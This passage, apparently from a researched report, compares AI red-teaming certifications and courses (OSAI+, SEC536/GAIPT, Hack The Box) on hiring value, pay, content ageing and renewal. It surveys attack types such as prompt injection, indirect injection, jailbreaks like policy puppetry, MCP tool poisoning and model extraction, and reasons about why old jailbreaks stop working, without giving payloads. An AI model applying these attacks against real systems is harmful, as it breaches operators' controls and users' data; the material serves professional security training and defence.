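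ISC2's chief executive told Axios that employers had kept asking for its planned AI certification, but those employers may not require it later.

Screening is another reason employers ask for certifications. In Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers*, recruiter David Gadd says companies increasingly use certifications as barriers to entry because so many people apply. He says large companies often use software that searches applications for particular words, including the names of certifications.

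Suppose 200 people apply for a testing job and 40 of them list OSCP. Screening software passes only those 40 to the hiring manager, who chooses one after a practical test and interviews. The manager can truthfully say that OSCP didn't decide who got the job, since all 40 had it, but the software rejected the other 160 applicants because they didn't list it.

An applicant with OSAI+ but not OSCP would be among the 160 unless someone had added the new name to the search. A new credential therefore helps least during screening, even if it would have impressed the hiring manager. Until employers know the name, applicants should also list the specific skills behind it, such as prompt injection and testing AI agents, because recruiters are more likely to search for those.

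Adverts also miss certifications that people earn after they are hired. In an ISC2 survey that Axios reported in 2022, 55% of security professionals said their organisations required employees to hold a vendor-neutral certification. Some of those employers may hire people without one and pay for the exam later.

Employers may commonly train their existing testers in AI testing instead of hiring new ones. When Gerosa and colleagues asked how organisations fill gaps in cybersecurity skills, 53% of respondents preferred to train existing staff and 24% preferred to hire. Members of Paul Campbell's team at Cisco, for example, took AI-300 when they already had jobs. If most buyers are employers with existing testers, a provider could sell many exams without its credential ever appearing in a job advert.

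Researchers could find out whether employers value these credentials by asking companies about recent decisions instead of opinions. They might ask who applied for the last AI testing job, who was interviewed, who got the offer and what credentials each person had. Comparing applicants with similar experience would show whether a credential improved their chances at each stage. Researchers could also ask which exams the company had paid for in the past year.

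### Portfolios, bug reports and older certifications

A portfolio can show parts of the job that most exams leave out. For example, an applicant could attack FinBot, the free lab for AI agents, and publish a report with the attack's success rate and a fix. A hiring manager could read the report in ten minutes and judge the applicant's reasoning as well as the result. Agha told Axios that many of the best applicants had taught themselves to analyse malware or wrote about security online.

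But applicants choose what goes into a portfolio, so it may leave out many failed attempts. A language model could also have done the work, as it could in an unsupervised exam, so the employer should question the applicant about the work at the interview.

A bug report is often stronger evidence of skill than a certification. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses in their products, and OpenAI's red team specialist job includes work on its Safety Bug Bounty. If a company accepts a report, its own staff have confirmed that the weakness was real. Unlike an exam candidate, the finder also didn't know in advance that there was a weakness to find.

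Bug reports have drawbacks too. The company may not let the finder publish the details, and a skilled tester may search for weeks and find nothing. A single report can also be luck. An exam gives every candidate a similar task and a result within a known time, which suits people who can't spend weeks searching unpaid. But exams cost money, and Agha points out that people who can afford them end up with more credentials.

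Recruiters already know OSCP. It shows practical skill with the networks and applications around an AI system, though not the ability to attack the AI system itself. OffSec bans chatbots in the OSCP exam, so passing it is also better evidence of unaided skill than passing OSAI+.

OSCP is probably the better first purchase for an applicant with neither certification, because it already appears in adverts for testers, including at a bank that wants them to assess AI. OSAI+ makes more sense for someone who has OSCP or several years of testing experience but little AI work to show. Someone with accepted bug reports on AI products may not need either, at least for jobs like those at OpenAI and Gray Swan.

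### Government rules and client contracts

Some employers need certified staff regardless of what they think of the exams. The US Defense Department's 8140 policy sets qualifications for people who do cyber work for the department, including contractors. Certifications tied to the policy are often mandatory for contractor jobs, according to Abnormal AI's *Which Cybersecurity Certifications Do Employers Value Most?*. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 24% of organisations said the policy affected their hiring, a smaller share than for European and other American rules (SANS Institute).

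The Defense Department approves individual certifications for specific kinds of work, so its approval of a company's older exam doesn't cover that company's new AI exam. Anyone who wants an AI credential mainly for defence work should look for its exact name on the department's current list before paying.

Client contracts can have the same effect. CREST, a professional body for security testing companies, also certifies individual testers. In its advert for a *Senior Consultant, Red Team, Offensive Security*, Kroll asks for a CREST red team certification suited to work on CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme for simulated attacks on financial firms. Applicants without one must be able to earn it during probation. Kroll's example, CREST Certified Red Team Specialist, is a general red team certification, not an AI one.

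None of the four adverts from AI companies and consultancies in the table lists a credential as needed to satisfy a government rule or a client's contract. If a scheme like CBEST began to require an AI testing credential, consultancies would have to employ people who held it, and demand could rise within months.

In ISC2's survey of certification holders, 34% said they looked for certifications recognised in skills frameworks, among which ISC2 includes the 8140 policy. Providers therefore have a reason to advertise any official connection prominently.

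Carahsoft, a reseller that promotes OffSec's *OSAI* white paper, offers OffSec's products through two contracts for public bodies in the US. These contracts make it easier for an agency to buy the training, but they don't mean that the agency accepts OSAI+ as a qualification for a job.

### Whether a credential raises pay

Providers often suggest that their credentials lead to better-paid work. OffSec says that people who learn offensive AI security now will be able to get "higher-value consulting engagements", but gives no figures.

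In ISC2's survey, 67% of holders of vendor-neutral certifications said these had led to higher pay. However, 91% of the employed respondents were in managerial roles, and pay usually rises as people gain experience and move into management. Someone who passed an exam and got a promotion the next year may not know how much the exam helped. ISC2 didn't survey similar people without certifications, so its figure can't show how many holders would have got a rise anyway.

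The AI Workforce Consortium found that the median advertised salary in US security adverts asking for AI skills was 14.9% higher than the median for all US security adverts. Cisco's report concludes that "the premium is real". The comparison doesn't adjust for experience, city or employer, so it doesn't show that an individual tester would earn 14.9% more by learning about AI. It also concerns skills rather than credentials.

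A difference in seniority alone could produce a gap of about this size. Suppose junior jobs pay $100,000 and senior jobs pay $150,000, whether or not they involve AI. If 60% of the adverts for AI skills are senior, their average salary is $130,000. If 30% of all security adverts are senior, the overall average is $115,000. The average for the AI adverts is then 13% higher than the overall average.

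Advertised salaries can also mislead because not every employer publishes them. In the privacy study, Yener and colleagues warn that adverts with salaries come disproportionately from places and organisations where disclosure is required or common, including several expensive cities. Their salary figures may therefore be too high for privacy jobs in general.

Pay in the AI red team adverts also varies for reasons other than credentials. OpenAI offers $347,000 to $490,000 for its engineering job and $198,000 to $320,000 for its specialist job, while Gray Swan offers $110,000 to $185,000. Neither company names a certification in these adverts. OpenAI asks for at least seven years' experience for the engineering job and Gray Swan asks for at least one, so simply comparing their pay would show very little about the value of an exam.

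CSET's *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications*, an older study from a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that there was little data on how people with AI certifications fare in the job market. Exam providers could help fill this gap by comparing candidates who only just passed with those who only just failed, since the two groups probably have almost the same skills. If those who passed earned more a year later, the certification would be a likely reason. Researchers would also have to record who failed at first but passed on a later attempt, since those people would have the certification too.

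A small raise would be enough to cover the price of a credential. OffSec's OSAI+ course and exam cost $1,749 in June. A tester on $120,000 who got a 2% raise because of OSAI+ would earn an extra $2,400 a year before tax and recover the fee in about nine months, not counting the value of 50 to 100 hours of study. But a 2% effect would be far too small to see in the salary comparisons above, because differences in experience and location could easily hide it.

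## How quickly the content dates: course versions over time

A tester who passed an exam in 2026 may still list it on their CV in 2030, when some of what they learned will no longer work. Most courses on attacking AI are too new to have much history, but dated versions of a few show that their makers have so far mostly added material and dropped very little. Named jailbreaks and the details of particular products are likely to date fastest, while the main types of attack and the method of testing for them last much longer.

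### SEC536 in May and November 2026

In May, SANS Institute listed SEC536 as an alpha, or early test version. It took two days, had 10 labs and didn't lead to an exam. By late November, the course took three days, had 15 labs and prepared students for GAIPT.

| Change from May to November | Labs |
|---|---|
| Kept | AI assistants, reconnaissance, prompt injection, jailbreaks and weight theft, computer vision, architecture flaws, mass assignment and hidden features, alignment, agents, MCP servers |
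| Added | Memory and context poisoning, timing side channels, model theft and extraction, sycophancy, stored cross-site scripting |
| Dropped | None |

SANS expanded the course by half in six months, probably because the original version was incomplete rather than because researchers had discovered five new attacks. Stored cross-site scripting is decades old, researchers described model extraction in 2016, and side-channel attacks were already on the May syllabus, though without their own lab. The course's growth is therefore weak evidence of how fast the subject is changing.

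The descriptions of individual tricks changed more than the lab titles did. In May, the learning goals for MCP servers included SQL injection (slipping database commands into ordinary input) and tools whose names imitate trusted ones with look-alike characters. The November description lists tool poisoning and rug pulls instead. SANS may still teach the earlier tricks, since the lab has the same title.

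GIAC words its exam objectives for GAIPT even more generally. MCP is the only specific protocol in them, and candidates must be familiar with "popular prompt injection techniques". GIAC can therefore update the questions as techniques change without rewriting the objective. But people who pass in 2027 and 2030 could face quite different exams under the same description.

Sales pages also go out of date. In November, SANS Institute still described SEC536 in one place as "two days of attacks". The course's laptop requirements still listed Windows 10, more than a year after Microsoft ended standard support for it.

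### The Hack The Box path in its first year

Hack The Box published its path as it built it, so the path's history is easier to follow. The table combines four Hack The Box sources: the launch announcement (Hack The Box, 2025), a learner's record (*Student Transcript*, 2025), the nine planned topics (*The complete list of Q1 2025 releases and updates*, 2025), and the announcement of the module that covers MCP (*Be careful who you trust*, 2025).

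| Date | State of the path |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | First modules available |
| 24 February 2025 | Three modules |
| 2 May 2025 | Nine topics listed, with no mention of MCP or agents |
| About 30 August 2025 | Module on applications and systems released, including MCP |
| 7 January 2026 | Complete path announced |

The plan from May 2025 held up well. Hack The Box's *Full AI Red Teamer Job Role Path now available* lists the 12 finished modules, which cover all nine planned topics at least partly. "AI deployment attacks" seems to have become the module on applications and systems, which also includes MCP, a topic the plan hadn't mentioned. "Model attacks" probably grew into the three evasion modules.

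Hack The Box's *New Learning Module* describes a module, separate from the path's 12, in which learners write the code that checks an agent's proposed tool calls before running them. Learners can complete the path without taking this module.

### Conference classes from 2023 and 2024

NVIDIA organised its 2023 Black Hat class by type of attack, and the current syllabuses still include all those types in some form. A student from that class would have little to unlearn but would need to learn some newer topics. The 2023 module list doesn't mention RAG or agents, and MCP didn't exist yet.

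Microsoft's class, first taught in 2024, shows more change in the tools. Black Hat lists Semantic Kernel, LangChain, NeMo Guardrails and Counterfit for it. The same two instructors teach a newer on-demand course, Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*, which adds an introduction to agents and gives Garak, PyRIT and LangChain as example tools. Only LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, appears in both lists. The newer course isn't billed as an update, and its list gives only examples, so the instructors may still use the other tools.

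General security courses have also started to teach this material. SANS (2025) added prompt injection and attacks on APIs to SEC504, its long-running course on hacking techniques and incident handling. If other general courses do the same, every penetration tester may learn basic prompt injection, leaving specialist courses to cover the harder material.

### How old the attacks are

Much of what these new courses teach is fairly old. The table gives the year researchers or companies first published some of these subjects. A2A (Agent2Agent) is Google's protocol for communication between agents. Policy puppetry is a jailbreak that disguises a request as a configuration file.

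| Subject | First published | A course that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding innocent words to get past a spam filter | 2005 | Hack The Box path |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 2014 | Hack The Box path |
| DeepFool | 2015 | Hack The Box path |
| Membership inference | 2016 | Hack The Box path |
| Model extraction through queries | 2016 | SEC536 |
| RAG | 2020 | AI-300 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | SEC536 |
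| MCP | November 2024 | AI-300 |
| A2A | April 2025 | AI-300 |
| Policy puppetry | April 2025 | SEC536 |

In the Hack The Box path, the modules on machine learning basics, data attacks, evasion and privacy make up 158 of the 230 sections, or 69%. An instructor could have taught most of that material before ChatGPT came out.

AI-300 is newer, but nine of the 11 modules that OffSec released in March 2026 could have existed in their present form two years earlier. The exceptions are the module on multi-agent systems and A2A protocols and the one on MCP and tools, and even these include older material. By early 2024, developers were already connecting models to tools and getting several agents to work together, so an instructor could have taught impersonation between agents without A2A.

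New protocols take months to reach the courses. Hack The Box released its MCP material about nine months after MCP came out, and OffSec taught A2A almost a year after Google announced it. Until a course covers a new protocol, testers have to work from the protocol's specification and researchers' reports.

Sometimes a protocol doesn't last long enough to justify making a course about it. The training company DeepLearning.AI had a course on ACP, another protocol for agents, whose developers joined the A2A project in September 2025. According to *Course Update*, a notice on the company's forum, the ACP course would soon be replaced by one on A2A, due on 11 February 2026. The ACP course wasn't a security course, but a security module on ACP would have become obsolete just as quickly. A student who had learned how one agent can impersonate another could still have used that knowledge on A2A,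 though.

### New editions of OWASP and ATLAS

Courses also become outdated when the frameworks they cite change. OWASP published its first list of risks for language-model applications in August 2023 and the 2025 edition in November 2024, with prompt injection first in both.

Six of the ten risks kept roughly the same meaning. OWASP broadened denial of service into "unbounded consumption", which includes running up a victim's bill, and turned overreliance on models into "misinformation". Insecure plugin design and model theft no longer have their own entries, and OWASP added entries for leaked system prompts and weaknesses in embeddings.

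The renumbering can mislead anyone using old course notes. LLM02 meant insecure handling of a model's output in 2023, but it means sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition. A tester who copied "LLM02" from a 2023 slide into a report on the furniture shop could send the shop's engineers to the wrong page.

OWASP then published a separate list for agents in December 2025. MITRE revises ATLAS more often. It started the catalogue in 2020 under another name, then added techniques against language models in 2023 and 14 against agents in October 2025.

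When Hack The Box launched its path, it promised labs "fully covering" ATLAS and OWASP's lists for language models and machine learning. ATLAS gained its agent techniques before Hack The Box finished the path. A buyer therefore can't check a claim of full coverage unless it includes a date or an edition number.

### Whether old attacks still work

A syllabus can list a technique for years after it has stopped working on most models. The best way to check whether techniques still work would be to run jailbreaks published in 2023 many times each, against both the models their authors attacked and a current one. None of the four main providers appears to publish such a comparison. SANS already teaches a measured success rate for each jailbreak technique and could repeat the measurements with every new version of the course.

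The weaker evidence, such as the published Gandalf solutions that failed for a later player, suggests that individual prompts often stop working. *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* notes that developers have trained many current models on known injections and jailbreaks, so testers can't rely on basic attacks. Publishing a prompt helps developers train against it, so the best-known prompts may be among the first to fail.

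Indirect prompt injection has kept working much longer than the individual prompts used to carry it out. Developers had known about it for years when contestants used it to hijack agents running on all 13 models in a contest that NIST helped to analyse.

Claims that an old trick "still works" are hard to assess without the number of attempts. Suppose a jailbreak worked 80% of the time on a 2023 model and works 5% of the time on a new one. Someone who tries it 20 times on the new model has a 64% chance of at least one success, and could truthfully post a screenshot of that success despite the much lower success rate.

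Old attacks can also work well when the target model is old. If the furniture shop downloaded an open model in 2023 and never replaced it, prompts from 2023 should work about as well as they did then. Testers who have identified the model therefore have a reason to try old prompts before writing new ones.

### What lasts and what doesn't

The evidence supports dividing course content roughly into four groups. Their lifetimes are estimates, since most of the courses are less than two years old.

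| Content | Example | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Named tricks and tool commands | The wording of a jailbreak; the commands for PyRIT | Months to a couple of years |
| Product and protocol details | How an MCP server describes its tools | As long as developers use that version |
| Types of attack | Indirect injection, evasion, model extraction | Ten years or more |
| Method | Finding trust boundaries, agreeing a scope, writing a report | Decades, with adjustments |

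Some specific attack techniques stay relevant for years. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a named attack with a one-line formula, still works on ordinary image classifiers after 12 years. Stored cross-site scripting is even older, and SANS added a lab on it only this year.

What an attack relies on seems to predict how long it will keep working better than its age or specificity does. FGSM relies on the gradients that developers use to train nearly all neural networks. Indirect prompt injection relies on models reading instructions and documents as a single stream of text. Developers can't remove either property without changing how they build the system. A jailbreak's wording usually relies on a gap in a model's safety training, which the developer may close in the next version.

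A type of attack can also remain after its name goes out of date. OWASP's 2023 entry on insecure plugins came out when ChatGPT had plugins, which OpenAI retired in 2024. Testers who had learned to check how a plugin handled hostile input could check an MCP server the same way a year later.

The testing method needs some updating too. Belt, whose penetration testing habits carried over to AI systems, is mostly right to conclude that "the novelty is the model in the loop, not the methodology". But a web tester who has always reported a flaw with one screenshot has to learn to repeat the attack and count the successes.

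Students can use this division to decide what to focus on. SEC536 covers ten named jailbreak techniques, and few of them will probably work as well in 2029 as they do now. The same section teaches students to work out which layer of defence blocked a request, a skill that should stay useful as long as companies put filters around their models.

### When the credentials expire

Providers set different validity periods for their certifications. OffSec offers two certifications through a single exam, OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which expires after three years. GIAC certifications last four years under its *Renewal* rules. The certification from Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass* lasts one year. Hack The Box's *Certificate Validation* says the company's certifications don't expire. TryHackMe's AI security exam, AI1, is valid for three years so that holders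 keep up with new threats.

| Credential | Valid for | Renewal fee, where listed |
|---|---|---|
| OSAI | No expiry | None |
| OSAI+ | 3 years | $145 a year |
| GIAC certifications | 4 years | $499 every four years |
| Learn Prompting's certification | 1 year | – |
| COAE | No expiry | None |
| TryHackMe's AI1 | 3 years | – |

EC-Council's certifications generally follow a three-year cycle, but candidates should check that this applies to COASP.

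Everyone who passes OffSec's exam receives both OSAI and OSAI+. The first OSAI+ certifications expire in 2029. After that, an applicant who lists only OSAI may have let OSAI+ lapse, but still has a valid certification.

This field changes a lot in three or four years. A four-year certificate issued in November 2021 would have stayed valid until November 2025, a period in which ChatGPT, indirect prompt injection, MCP and A2A all arrived. Learn Prompting's one-year limit fits this pace better, though in March 2026 its sales page still described what AI could do "in 2024".

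An expiry date matters less if employers can see when someone passed and what the exam covered at the time. ISTQB, which certifies software testers, numbers the versions of its syllabus. According to ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*, the new syllabus for testing AI systems adds generative AI, drops the use of AI for testing, and has seven chapters instead of 11. Training companies must update their courses and have them reaccredited, but people certified under version 1.0 don't have to retake anything. An employer who knows the version can look up what the holder studied. Providers of AI penetration testing exams could print a version number on their certificates at almost no cost.

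### What renewal credits measure

Most renewals don't require another exam. Holders can instead collect continuing education credits, which mostly record time spent on approved activities. The provider checks that an activity took place and was relevant, but not what the holder learned from it.

GIAC's *CPE Information* requires 36 credits over four years for renewal. Holders can claim up to 12 for work experience, 12 for activities such as watching webcasts, and 12 for hacking contests and similar exercises. These can cover all 36, so someone who passes GAIPT in 2027 could renew it in 2031 without studying any attack on AI discovered since the exam. SEC536 carries 18 credits, half the total.

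OffSec's handbook sets similar rules for its older expiring certifications. Holders need 120 credits over three years and earn one for each hour of a security webinar, up to 40 a year, so they could earn all 120 by watching webinars. A module on starting a career in cybersecurity may also count towards some certifications. OffSec offers three ways to renew OSAI+, but the detailed rules may differ from those in the handbook.

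EC-Council gives credits for reading security books, going to conferences, and taking an exam on a newer version of a certification, but only the exam would directly test whether someone had kept up.

Renewing through credits also costs less than taking a recertification exam. OffSec's maintenance fee comes to $435 over three years, while the handbook lists the exam at $799. Holders who want a fresh three-year certification can take the exam without paying the maintenance fees. The exam is much better evidence of current skill, but holders risk failing it.

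Credits have some value because they encourage people to keep learning, and a tester who attacks AI systems every week may learn more from work than from preparing for an exam. Retaking an exam is also pointless if the provider hasn't updated it. A short practical task every year would be a reasonable compromise. The provider could give every holder two hours to attack a small system built around something new, such as a protocol released since their exam, and renew the certification of those who succeed.

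### Who receives the updates

Buyers of a new course often pay for an unfinished product, so it matters whether they get the parts that arrive later.

People who have bought OffSec's AI-300 course can download the text as a PDF, which they keep, but the file won't update. After their access ends, they can get updated materials through OffSec's $299 annual membership. The membership covers only courses bought before joining, and people who studied through an employer's Learn Enterprise subscription don't qualify for the course materials. Members also get a large set of general practice labs, but OffSec doesn't list the course's own labs among the benefits. Early buyers waiting for AI-300's promised challenge labs may want to ask whether the membership includes them.

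GIAC is more generous to people who renew. The $499 fee includes the latest digital course books, audio files and any lab files, though printed books cost another $199 plus shipping for those who renew with credits. Holders don't have to use these materials to renew. GIAC has also offered cheap updates to exam testers. According to its *GAIPS Beta FAQs*, candidates invited to try a different AI exam could buy access to the current version of that exam's course for $299.

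Students who took SEC536 in May got 10 labs instead of 15. SANS lets them keep a virtual machine with those labs, so they can go on practising, but it doesn't promise them the other five. They also had no certification to renew, which is the usual way to get new course books.

Hack The Box says it constantly updates its labs and modules. Learners who unlock a module keep it permanently, but new modules cost extra. In *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review*, the reviewer expected to unlock the whole path with one month's subscription at $38. The company then added more modules, which nearly doubled the path's price in Hack The Box credits, and the reviewer had to pay for a second month. Someone who waited until the path was complete could have unlocked everything with one month of a $68 plan.
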